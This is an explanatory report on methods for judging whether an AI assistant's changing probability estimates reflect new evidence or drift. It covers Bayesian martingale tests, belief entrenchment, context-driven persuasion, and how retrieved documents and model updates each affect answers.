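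The researchers also checked whether the weights of evidence added up. If one result supports a hypothesis and another counts against it, the effect of seeing both should equal the sum of their separate effects. For the untrained Qwen3 without reasoning, the combined effect differed from that sum by 7.5 decibans, or a factor of almost 6 in the odds. After the training on probabilities, the versions that state a probability in words were off by less than 1 deciban.

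This overreaction and the earlier finding that every model tested moved less than Bayes' rule requires can both hold, because the two studies calculated the required change differently. The earlier study used probabilities the models themselves assigned, whereas this one uses the outcomes of real experiments. If a model's likelihoods overstate the strength of weak results, it can move less than those likelihoods imply and still move further than the facts warrant. The hypotheses here were an artificial mixture, half true and half false, and the results came as short structured summaries, so the slopes may not carry over to papers or news.

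### Long conversations and long books

In the studies above, the experimenters decided what counted as evidence. In a long chat, a model also reads a lot of text that nobody intends as evidence for the question being asked. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again.

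Models often changed their positions after another model argued the opposite side for ten rounds, either on a moral dilemma or on whether to grant a risky request. GPT-5 changed 55% of its positions after a debate and 73% after factual persuasion, while Claude 4 Sonnet changed 25% after a debate. It is hard to say how much change would have been right, because the other model gave relevant arguments but was arguing for one side, and many of the questions had no factual answer.

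Reading is a better test of influence without argument. The models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, then answered questions on issues such as gun control and single-use plastics. Grok 4 changed 27% of its answers, and the other five models changed between 7% and 18%. Some of these answers might have changed if the models had simply been asked again, but changes in what the models said tended to follow the politics of the text, which random variation would not produce. When the models searched for material themselves, they changed only 2 to 11% of their answers, possibly because they kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

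To find out whether relevant passages caused the change, Geng and colleagues ranked the sentences of six texts by how closely their meaning matched each question, then blacked out the closest matches. In this smaller experiment, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, whether or not the 200 most relevant sentences were blacked out. A text's general tone or outlook may therefore be enough to shift an answer. Grok 4 also changed 90% of its answers after reading only the 50 most relevant sentences, so relevant passages alone could be enough too. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed so few answers that its results are hard to interpret. Similarity of meaning is also a crude guide to relevance, because a general argument for tradition can bear on gun control without mentioning guns.

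Such a shift is drift if no relevant argument explains it, even though the model has not changed. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by one of the researchers, misleadingly describes Grok 4 as "trained" on the conservative texts. The texts were in the model's input and its weights stayed the same, so a new chat without them would remove their influence. An evaluator who always opens a new chat will therefore miss drift that a user may see after weeks of talking to the assistant.

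A model's actions can also differ from its stated positions. Geng and colleagues gave models tasks in which the choice of a tool or an action implied a position. After the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions in 40% of cases but its stated positions in only 25%, while GPT-5 changed its stated positions more often than its actions. When one model tried to persuade another, stated positions mostly changed in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. If an assistant acts for its users, an evaluator should test its actions as well as its answers.

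### Do laboratory results predict behaviour in real use?

A model that responds well to evidence in an experiment may not do so in a product. Experimenters usually give the model one short, clear piece of evidence and often state how reliable it is. A deployed assistant has to find the evidence, often among conflicting pages, then judge its source and recognize that it matters.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Assessing Large Language Models in Updating Their Forecasts with New Information*, tested models under more realistic conditions. They paired questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, with 1,613 news items. They then compared how much a model changed its forecast after reading the news with how much the human forecasters had changed theirs. Models often updated too little or inconsistently, whereas those in the biology experiments overreacted. This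 suggests that a model's sensitivity to one kind of evidence doesn't reliably predict its sensitivity to another.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. Yuan and colleagues found times when someone had commented on a question, then chose the news article that best matched the comment. That article may not have been why the forecasters changed their predictions, so a model that didn't change its own could have been right. They also tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about today's leading assistants.

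Even much stronger models struggle with long histories. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could report the current state from a record of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between slots in a warehouse. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's failures were replies that reached the length limit. Given a short summary of the current state instead, both models answered all 40 correctly. Few users ask an assistant to follow 2,048 dependent steps, so these failure rates do not apply to ordinary chats, but they show that a model that handles a brief, clear update may still fail over a long history.

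In simpler tests, smaller models often answered with an old value after an update. When Qwen2.5-7B made this mistake, Guo and colleagues could still read the current value from its internal activity, so the model had the new information but did not use it. The same could happen to an assistant that has a March page and an April page about the heart drug in its input. It might pass a positive control by reporting the trial's size, but still base its estimate for the drug on the older page.

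For these reasons, a laboratory result is more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. If the assistant ignores a clear report of the trial in repeated tests, the trial is a poor explanation for its rise to 80% in April. If it responds to the report, the trial could explain the rise, but the evaluator still has to show that news of the trial reached the assistant and that nothing else caused the rise.

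The evaluator can bring the experiment closer to real use by running it in the product itself, where the provider's system prompt applies, and by placing the trial among other documents. Varying the strength of the evidence also helps. Starting from 30%, trials with likelihood ratios of 2, 6 and 20 should lead to answers of 46%, 72% and 90%. Repeating these tests in every wave with the same invented trials also shows whether the assistant has changed how it weighs evidence. For example, the trial with a ratio of 6 might move the March version from 30% to 60% and the April version from 30% to 80%. An ordinary control question would miss this difference because the two versions agree when they have no evidence. But the April version would give a higher answer than the March version after any favourable trial, so part of its response to the real one would come from the change of version.

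## Can the pattern of changes alone reveal unjustified movement?

In a controlled experiment, the evaluator chooses the evidence and knows how strong it is. Often, though, the evaluator has only a record of an assistant's past answers, and people disagree about how much the news between those answers should have changed them. Bayes' rule still limits how a series of probabilities can behave, whatever the evidence was. If an assistant's answers break those limits often enough, its updating is faulty.

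### Why the average change should be zero

Suppose that in March the assistant gives the heart drug a 30% chance of working, and a trial is due to report in April. A result as favourable as the one in the earlier example would raise its answer to 72%. The chance of such a result is 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 10%, or 25%. If the result is less favourable, the answer should drop to 16%. The average of the two possible April answers, weighted by their chances, is 0.25 × 72% + 0.75 × 16%, or 30%, the same as the March answer.

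The same holds for any evidence. If the assistant expected its April answer to average 40%, it would already have grounds for saying 40% in March. A rational reasoner's expected next belief therefore equals its present belief, which probability theorists call the martingale property. The assistant can still predict a three-in-four chance that its answer will fall. But the possible rise is three times as large as the possible fall, so the average change is zero.

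### Movement should match the fall in uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin derived a test from this property in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Over any period, a rational reasoner's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, as in the heart trial.

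| Trial result | Chance | New answer | Squared movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 25% | 72% | 0.1764 | 0.0084 |
| Not favourable | 75% | 16% | 0.0196 | 0.0756 |
| Weighted average | | 30% | 0.0588 | 0.0588 |

To prove this, suppose an answer moves from *p* to *q*. Its squared movement minus its fall in uncertainty is (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). The first factor is fixed before the evidence arrives, and the second averages zero by the martingale property, so the product averages zero too. The product is positive when an answer moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away. It is always zero when an answer starts at exactly 50%, so the test cannot detect a fault in that change.

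Now suppose an assistant's answers over six waves are 50%, 70%, 40%, 70%, 40% and 70%. The answer changes once by 20 points and four times by 30, so the squared movement is 0.04 + 4 × 0.09, or 0.40. Uncertainty falls only from 0.25 to 0.21, or by 0.04. The squared movement is ten times what we would expect from that fall in uncertainty.

### One series of answers proves nothing

A rational reasoner can easily produce a mismatch like that. In the table, the movement after a favourable trial is 21 times the fall in uncertainty, although the reasoner follows Bayes' rule exactly. Movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal only on average over the results that could have occurred.

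Repeated reversals can also be rational. Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 working paper describes two politicians who take turns risking a gaffe. Each turn carries a one-in-four chance of a gaffe that loses that politician the election. A perfect forecaster gives the politician whose turn it is a 43% chance of winning. This rises to 57% if he avoids a gaffe, then falls back to 43% if his rival also avoids one. There is a 42% chance of three turns without a gaffe, in which case the forecast keeps reversing and uncertainty doesn't fall.

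Very large movement can count against a single series. A question that starts at 50% and is eventually settled has an expected movement of 0.25. Movement can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time, because exceeding it more often would push the average above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove a tighter limit of about 2.1 and believe from numerical work that the true limit is near 1.31. The movement in the six answers above is well below that. Even if the event then failed to happen, the drop from 70% to 0% would bring the total to only 0.89.

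In practice, an evaluator therefore subtracts the fall in uncertainty from the movement on each question, averages the differences over many questions, and checks whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total squared movement of at least 3 across the questions. The heart trial has an expected movement of 0.0588, so an evaluator would need about 51 such questions, with one trial each, to reach that total.

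Detecting a modest fault takes more data. Augenblick and Rabin simulated reasoners who treated evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 as if the ratio were 3.7. With 100 pieces of evidence on each question, the test detected the fault 10% of the time with 10 questions and 62% with 100. These figures assume the questions are independent. A model update can change hundreds of answers at once, so an evaluator should treat the changes within a wave as related. A year of monthly waves then provides only eleven sets of changes.

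With enough data, the test finds faults. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts of geopolitical events by 3,408 people and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Predictions of winners by a baseball website's algorithm moved 7% too little. Augenblick and Rabin still describe the algorithm as well calibrated, meaning that teams it gave a 70% chance won about 70% of the time.

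The test depends on probabilities having fixed limits of 0 and 100%. If the assistant instead estimates how many lives the drug saves per 1,000 operations, the evaluator can't show that any series of estimates is irrational without also knowing how uncertain each one was. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) shows how to test one form of calibration from revisions alone when forecasters give a full probability distribution for such a number.

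### Noise looks like overreaction

Sampling noise adds movement without reducing uncertainty. If each measured answer has a standard error of σ, noise adds 2σ² on average to the squared movement of each change. In the earlier example, single answers had a standard deviation of 10 points, so asking once per wave would add 0.02 per change. Over twelve waves, the 11 changes would add 0.22, nearly as much as the 0.25 expected from all the evidence on a question that starts at 50%. Averaging 20 answers per wave cuts the total added by noise to 0.011.

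Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, checked this on a simulated reasoner that followed Bayes' rule perfectly. Once they added noise to its reported beliefs, the uncorrected test wrongly showed excess movement of 0.024 per step. Noise makes successive changes reverse each other, and their correction uses these reversals to estimate the noise. It brought the figure to about zero. An evaluator who asks 20 times per wave can more simply split the answers into two halves, calculate the change in each, and multiply the two changes together instead of squaring one. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel out on average.

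### Do models move towards what they already believe?

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested the same property with a regression, which fits a straight line through many pairs of starting beliefs and changes:

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant + error

*M* is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. Suppose *M* is 0.1 and the line crosses zero at 50%. An answer of 80% rises to 83% on average, and one of 20% falls to 17%. The model moves further towards the side it already favours, regardless of what its reasoning finds, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A rational reasoner's belief should also strengthen on some questions and weaken on others, but these changes should cancel out on average.

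They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. In some prompts, the models were told to question their first view, and in others to argue only for it. GPT-4o acted as the judge and assigned a probability to each step of the reasoning.

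With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and topic had a positive score. The average per step was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for opinions. He and colleagues report an average of 0.086 for paper reviews, but the individual scores in their table average about 0.057, and give 0.086 only if the minus signs are ignored. All three negative scores came from prompts that told the model to argue for its first view, which should have made entrenchment worse. When models debated forecasting questions, 12 of 18 scores were negative, though none was clearly different from zero.

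Independent noise cannot explain the positive scores, because it pushes *M* down. An answer that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a fall. A more serious concern is that later steps may have influenced the judge, GPT-4o. It was told to score each step using only that step and the earlier ones, but it saw the whole chain of reasoning at once. Suppose a rational reasoner starts every question at 50% and ends half of them at 80% and half at 20%. A judge who has seen the endings might score the openings at 55% when the answer ends at 80% and 45% when it ends at 20%. *M* would then be positive without any entrenchment. Other models and two people agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's scores, but judges who saw the same chains could share this bias.

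A positive score also doesn't show whether the problem was the starting belief or the change. A model that starts with too cautious an estimate and then moves to a well-supported 90% would look entrenched, even though its final answer is better. On forecasting questions, the combinations with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions, which suggests that harmful entrenchment is at least part of the explanation. He and colleagues could not show the same link for paper reviews.

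Akke and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models choose experiments in chemistry and biology, see the results and choose again. After correction for noise, the models overreacted to the results with every type of prompt, and their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as after later ones. The two findings are compatible because He and colleagues studied models that were mostly reasoning about information they already had. A model may stick too closely to its view while it reasons and still give too much weight to the next result it reads.

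### Does a model have one set of beliefs?

These tests assume that the probabilities belong to a single coherent set of beliefs. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by having a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one reply. The model could see its earlier answers but received no new evidence, so the average probability of each option should have stayed the same. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

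Adding a few answers from separate, ordinary askings to the prompt reduced the shift, as did training the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. But the answers were not necessarily right once they settled down. On a test of common sense, Llama was correct 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues took its answer from a long series without adding those separate answers to the prompt. They conclude that the martingale property is necessary for rational updating but does not guarantee good probabilities.

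*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) used questions on which every option is correct, so that a lack of ability could not be mistaken for inconsistency. Larger size alone did not make models' beliefs more consistent as their context grew, but further training on code and mathematics did.

A model's stated probabilities may also be inconsistent with one another. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models part of a patient's record and asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new details would be with and without diabetes, and used these answers to calculate what the second probability should have been. The models' second answers typically differed from it by between 24 and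 50 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the first, even though the model had more information.

Pal and colleagues also asked models for probabilities on open forecasting questions, then had them bet against market odds. No model bet on the side favoured by its stated probability in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. The market odds were evidence that could justify revising a probability, but moving it only part of the way towards them would not change which side was the better bet. The instructions may have contributed to the mismatch, because the sample prompt in the paper works through only a bet on "yes".

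### When the test gives the wrong answer

Replacing the model between waves breaks the assumption that all the answers come from one set of beliefs, and the test may not detect it. Suppose an update raises every estimate by 8 points without any evidence. The excess movement is +0.032 for a question at 30% and −0.032 for one at 70%, so the two cancel. The Martingale Score also misses the shift, because the constant in the regression absorbs it. The average change would reveal the shift, but a month of good news could produce the same average, so the evaluator still needs control questions. The test can also raise a false alarm. An update that makes the assistant more cautious pulls answers towards 50%, which looks like overreaction to evidence even if both versions use evidence perfectly. The evaluator should therefore run the test separately on each version.

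Selecting questions after seeing the results can make a rational system fail the test. If the evaluator keeps only the drugs whose trials turned out well, every answer rises from 30% to 72%, and movement is 21 times the fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin therefore require questions to be selected using only what was known beforehand. Rounding usually matters less. In one of their simulations, rounding to the nearest 5% had almost no effect, while rounding to the nearest 10% raised the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction by 9%. The effect varied with the strength of the evidence and could raise or lower the ratio.

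A system can also pass while it updates on worthless evidence. Suppose an assistant gives each of many drugs a 50% chance of working, then reads one blog post about each. The posts are favourable half the time, whether or not the drug works. The assistant moves to 70% after a favourable post and 30% after an unfavourable one. Its movement is 0.04 and its uncertainty falls by 0.04, as they would if the posts were informative. A system that ignores all evidence also passes, because its answers never move.

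We could detect the assistant that trusts the blog once we knew which drugs worked. If half the drugs work, only half of those it put at 70% will do so. Adding the final answers of 0% or 100% to its record raises its average movement to 0.33, which is more than the 0.25 fall in uncertainty. Until then, its record looks the same as that of an assistant that read real trials, so passing the test doesn't show that any particular change was justified. Failing it on 200 questions would show that something was wrong with the updating, but not whether the heart drug's rise from 30% to 80% was one of the faulty changes.

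## How does access to retrieved documents complicate attribution?

To judge a single change, such as the heart drug's rise from 30% to 80%, an evaluator needs to know what the assistant read before each answer. A search-enabled assistant may read different pages in April because a journal has published a trial, the search engine has changed its ranking, or the new model searches with different words. Only the trial is new evidence, but any of the three could raise the answer.

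### From question to answer

The model turns the user's question into one or more search queries. Google says in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, can issue several related searches for one question. A search engine looks up each query in its index, a record of the pages it has collected, and returns a ranked list. Software then extracts passages from the top few results, within a length limit, and adds them to the model's input. The model writes its answer from these passages and what it learned in training.

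Any step of retrieval can change the answer. A new model may search for "randomised trial" where the old one searched for "does it work". The index gains and loses pages, and the search company can change its ranking without telling anyone. *VistaHop* (2026), a test of systems that search the web to answer questions about images, used a commercial search service that does not reveal which version of its ranking it is running.

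Some systems use a language model to pick the relevant results, so a model update can change the selection too. Yu and colleagues studied cases in which a newer version of Gemini Flash judged a page's relevance less accurately than an older one. With one set of instructions, the newer version gave too much weight to a single keyword, condition or side topic in 31% of these cases. Such a model might select a page that keeps repeating the drug's name instead of the report of the trial.

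The order of the passages also affects how much each one influences the answer. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, gave models eight papers at a time and measured how much each one influenced the text that followed. When they shuffled the same eight papers, the one in first place had 22 to 35% of the measured influence, depending on the model, compared with 12.5% for an equal share.

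### Which changes in the documents count as new evidence?

A document is new evidence if the assistant could not have retrieved it in the earlier wave and did retrieve it in the later one. An old trial counts as new if the search engine indexed it between the two waves.

| What changed by April | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| New publication | A journal publishes the heart trial | Yes, by as much as the trial warrants |
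| Larger index | The search engine adds a 2019 trial it did not cover before | Yes, because the trial is new to the system |
| Ranking | An old, favourable review moves from tenth place to first | No, because the review was already within reach |
| Lost page | The website that hosted an unfavourable trial closes | No, because the trial's results still stand |
| Planted material | A seller posts 40 pages that praise the drug | Hardly, because the seller would praise it anyway |

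The change in ranking is the hardest of these to judge. If the assistant reads only three pages, and a favourable review replaces an unfavourable one, a higher figure may be a sensible reading of them. But the literature on the drug has not changed since March, and the next reordering could lower the figure again. The rise is therefore drift, caused by the search engine rather than the model. A lost page can mislead similarly, because the assistant may respond as if the journal had retracted the trial.

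Search results can change quickly even when the correct answer stays the same. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) searched the web for 2,000 questions from each of two trivia benchmarks, then repeated the searches about three months later. On average, fewer than two of the top three pages appeared in both searches. The overlap, measured as shared pages divided by distinct pages across both lists, averaged 0.47 for one benchmark and 0.40 for the other. The new pages were still about as useful. When the small model Qwen3-8B used them to check its own answers, it stayed within its error limit, and the share of answers it was confident enough to judge changed by at most 6 percentage points. *Still Fresh?* (2026) similarly found that a 2025 collection of software documentation could still answer questions from 2023 and 2024, although much of the material had moved. These findings are less reassuring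 for questions about a disputed drug, because two pages on the same topic may support opposite conclusions.

Fact checks make new evidence easier to recognise because they have a known publication date. From February 2026, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about false claims just before publishing an article on each, and again afterwards. All the models that had mistaken a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window for a real one corrected their answers. Grok and one Gemini model used the new articles to correct their answers about a fake image of Earth, while two other Gemini models repeated the mistake. Grok also stopped attributing a false quotation to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then said he was not the mayor.

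A corrected answer that relies on an article published a few days earlier is good evidence of a justified update. Grok's new mistake about the mayor is not a justified update, although it appeared in the same reply as a correction. The test has weaknesses. Full Fact did not specify the exact versions of Grok and ChatGPT, so a model update could explain some of the changes. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface, not the consumer product, and Google said that the Gemini models were out of date.

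### An audit that changes only the documents

Ning and Li, in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, developed the Snapshot Compatibility Audit to measure how much a system's answers change when the available documents change. They took 400 questions from Natural Questions, a public benchmark, and searched FineWeb, a large collection of web pages divided into seven parts. They used two indexes, a small one containing one part and a large one containing all seven. For each question, the model read up to 1,200 characters from each of the top eight documents. They kept the model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash), the prompt and the settings the same.

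The model answered every question twice with each index. Ning and Li had saved the retrieved documents, so both repeats used identical text and could differ only through noise in the model. A language model then judged whether each pair of answers gave the same fact. It was not told which index the answers came from or which answer was correct.

The two answers from the small index are S1 and S2, and the two from the large index are L1 and L2. Four pairs contain one answer from each index (S1–L1, S1–L2, S2–L1 and S2–L2), and two pairs contain answers from the same index (S1–S2 and L1–L2). The audit subtracts the disagreement rate for same-index pairs from the rate for cross-index pairs. If the documents made no difference, all four answers would come from the same distribution, any two would be equally likely to disagree, and the result would average zero.

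Pairs disagreed 21.125% of the time across indexes, compared with 10.875% for repeats, a difference of 10.25 points (95% interval 7.2 to 13.4). An evaluator who had asked once per index would have attributed about twice as much disagreement to the documents as they caused. Subtracting the repeat rate matters even more when comparing exact wording, because 81% of pairs across indexes differed in wording, but so did 75% of repeats.

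The 10.25 points are not the percentage of questions whose answers changed. Suppose the system gives a particular answer with probability *p* on the small index and *q* on the large one. Two repeats on the small index agree with probability Σ*p*², where Σ means the sum over all possible answers. Two repeats on the large index agree with probability Σ*q*², and answers from different indexes agree with probability Σ*pq*. The measure is therefore

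½Σ*p*² + ½Σ*q*² − Σ*pq* = ½Σ(*p* − *q*)²

This formula squares each shift, so it gives much more weight to complete reversals than to small movements. A question whose answer goes from always "yes" to always "no" contributes 1, the maximum, while one that goes from 60% "yes" to 50% contributes 0.01. If every answer shifted by 10 points, the audit would report a change of 1 point.

### Why accuracy missed most of the changes

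Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points when the index grew, because gains offset most of the losses. In 800 matched comparisons, 46 answers went from correct to incorrect and 34 went from incorrect to correct. Another 155 changed from one answer that didn't match the benchmark's key to another that didn't, which had no effect on accuracy. Not all of these were wrong, since the scoring also rejected long answers that contained the right one.

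On 40 of the 400 questions, the two repeats on each index agreed, but both answers from the large index contradicted both from the small one. These stable reversals account for 10 of the 10.25 points of measured change. On 35 of the 40, none of the four answers matched the key, so the reversal did not affect accuracy.

The reversals differ in kind. When asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the system named the *Devastator* with the small index and the *Executor*, a different ship, with the large one. When asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the series *Line of Duty*, it first said it did not know, then correctly named Polly Walker. When asked for the top three horses in the Grand National, with no year given, it switched from the 2013 race to the 2019 one. The audit counts all three as changes, but only the second is clearly an improvement.

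Two repeats per index are enough to estimate an average over 400 questions, but too few to judge a single question. A system that picks between two answers at random, with equal odds whatever the index, will still produce the pattern of a stable reversal one time in eight. An evaluator who wants to know about the heart drug question would need many more repeats. Ning and Li also defined these reversals only after completing the main analysis.

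The effect was smaller on TriviaQA, a second benchmark. Over 200 questions, the excess disagreement was 2.1 points (interval 0.1 to 4.5), there were five stable reversals, and accuracy rose by 1.25 points. When a larger DeepSeek model answered 100 of the original questions, the excess was 8.75 points and accuracy rose by 3. The documents changed answers in all three tests, whether accuracy rose or fell.

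On Natural Questions, 79% of answer pairs agreed across the two indexes, even though the two sets of eight documents had only 1.2 in common on average and no question kept the same eight. A low overlap between the March and April pages is therefore weak evidence that retrieval caused a change in the answer.

The audit shows that the documents caused the extra disagreement, but not which document caused it or whether the new answers were justified. Ning and Li added the parts of the collection in one fixed order, so a different order might give a different figure. They used one family of models and one search service. No person checked the judgements of which answers matched, although an OpenAI model agreed with 96% of a sample. Their system searched with the user's question as written, whereas many products let the model write its own queries. The model was more accurate without documents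 (17.6% against 15.1% with the large index), so a well-designed product might behave differently.

### The exchange test

In the drug case, both the model and the documents changed. If the evaluator saved the passages the assistant read each month and can still run both models, they can test each model on each month's passages separately. This exchange test extends the earlier heart-trial experiment to everything the assistant read. Suppose the test gives these averages from 20 askings per cell, with search turned off so that the models read only the saved passages.

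| | March documents | April documents |
|---|---|---|
| March model | 30% | 62% |
| April model | 40% | 80% |

How much of the 50-point rise we attribute to the documents depends on whether we replace the documents or the model first. If we replace the documents first, the answer rises from 30% to 62%, so the documents account for 32 points and the model for the other 18. If we replace the model first, it accounts for 10 points and the documents for 40. Neither order is more correct, so one solution is to average the two results, which attributes 36 points to the documents and 14 to the model. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

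The two orders give different results because the effect of the documents depends on the model. The April documents raise the March model's answer by 32 points and the April model's by 40. The extra 8 points appear only when both the model and the documents change, and averaging the two orders attributes 4 points to each change.

Reporting all four figures is better than reporting only the average, because each measures a different effect. Without the model update, the new documents would have raised the answer by 32 points. The updated model's April answer would have been 40 points lower if the search had still returned the March documents.

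The four figures also show how much of the rise was justified. Suppose the two sets of documents differ only by the heart trial, with its likelihood ratio of 6. The trial justifies moving from 30% to 72%, so the March model moved 10 points too little. It also justifies moving from 40% to 80%, so the April model gave the trial the right weight. The April model's mistake, if it made one, was to start at 40% after reading the same March documents that had led the March model to 30%, and that 10-point difference is drift. The averages of 36 and 14 points can't reveal this, since they divide the rise by cause without showing whether each part was reasonable.

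Estimating an interaction precisely takes more data than estimating an average effect. If answers in each cell have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is about 2.2 for the 36-point average effect and 4.5 for the 8-point interaction. The 95% interval for the interaction runs from −1 to 17, so it could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of this size, the evaluator would need to ask the question about 49 times per cell.

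Evaluators need saved documents because a search run in March can't be repeated in April. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests web-browsing systems on old versions of websites, points out that live pages change unpredictably and that many sites block automated visitors. But in a replay with saved passages, the assistant can't run another search after reading the first results. The evaluator should also keep the passages in their original order, because the first one can have a large influence on the answer.

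### The two models may search for different things

The April model wrote the queries that found the "April documents" in the exchange test, so the documents' share of 36 points may include an effect of the model update.

To separate the two, the evaluator can let the March model search the web for itself in April. Suppose it then answers 35%, because its vaguer queries miss the trial. The changes now form a chain:

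| What the March or April model read | Answer | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| March model, March documents | 30% | |
| March model, its own April search | 35% | 5 points from changes in the web and the search engine |
| March model, documents found by the April model | 62% | 27 points from better queries |
| April model, the same documents | 80% | 18 points from how the model uses them |

In this version, most of the documents' effect depended on the new model's queries. The response to the trial can still be a justified update, because the trial did not exist in March and the assistant found it in April. But if the April model's queries had found only old reviews that the March model had overlooked, the same 27 points would be drift. How much of the change is attributed to each step again depends on the order of the steps.

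An evaluator can also run both models' search queries on the same day and compare the pages returned, before either model writes an answer. If the pages are similar, differences in how the models search probably explain little of the difference in their answers.

### A real test with the documents held fixed

Wang and colleagues compared 2025 and 2026 models from four open families (Qwen, Gemma, Nemotron and GLM) on proposing research ideas in 15 areas of machine learning, a task without right answers. Every model worked both with the same sets of eight papers, given as titles and abstracts in the same order, and without any papers. The exchange test uses older papers as its second condition instead of no papers.

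The researchers measured the variety of each model's ideas by the average distance in meaning between them. Giving the 2025 models papers made their ideas more varied by 0.015, while giving the 2026 models the same papers made their ideas less varied by 0.015. The variety of ideas based on the papers had hardly changed. The effect reversed because the newer models' ideas without papers had become more varied, by 0.027. An evaluator who looked only at the effect of the papers could easily conclude that the newer models used them worse.

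The interaction for quality went in the other direction. On a scale from 1 to 10, quality fell by 0.34 without papers but only by 0.09 with them, so the papers' relative advantage grew by 0.25. These are averages, and the results differed greatly between the families. The quality scores also came from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose ratings correlated only weakly (0.31) with those of three doctoral students on 20 ideas. The study is better evidence that an effect of retrieval can change with the model than of how large that change usually is.

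Wang and colleagues also looked for the most influential papers by removing one at a time and measuring how much the model's token probabilities changed for the same text. An evaluator can do a simpler version for the heart drug by deleting each saved page in turn and asking the question again. If the answer falls from 80% to 45% only when the trial report is deleted, that report was probably responsible. The method can miss a source that appears twice, because deleting one copy leaves the other.

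### Did search make chatbots repeat more false claims?

A well-known comparison by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, shows how hard attribution is without saved documents. NewsGuard regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the headline rate of false information nearly doubled in a year. The earlier figures appear in NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024).

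| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked it | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard attributes the rise to the spread of web search. Chatbots that used to decline questions about the news now search for an answer, and they treat unreliable sites as credible, including some that Russian operations have filled with false stories. This is plausible, but companies gave chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer questions at the same time, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes.

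The drop in refusals could account for the whole rise. In 2024, chatbots declined 31% of prompts. If they had answered those prompts and repeated the false claim in 55% of the answers, their total would already have been 35%. A rate that high is possible because a third of the prompts are designed to elicit misinformation, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, and chatbots may have declined these most often. Among the prompts they did answer, the rate of false claims rose from 26% to 35%, which is smaller than the increase across all prompts. Chatbots also debunked false claims more often.

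The two August audits also have no claims in common to serve as anchor items, because each audit covers ten false claims that are spreading that month. The 30 answers about each claim are not independent. If they were, a 17-point rise between audits of 300 answers each would be far too large to be chance. But if their correlation were 0.2, the standard error of the rise would be about 9 points, and the choice of claims could explain the rise.

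Comparing other months gives a different result. In July 2024, in the first edition of the audit, NewsGuard (2024) found that chatbots repeated false claims 30% of the time. A year later, the rate was a third lower, at 20%, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which covered eleven chatbots instead of ten. NewsGuard suggested that July 2025 had fewer breaking stories, so fact checks had time to appear. A month later the rate was 35%, a jump that a gradual spread of web search can't easily explain.

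Perplexity's result also doesn't fit either general explanation well. The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later. It was already searching the web in 2024, and because it debunked every claim then, it had no refusals to give up. Its decline must have another cause, such as harder claims, worse search results or a change in the model.

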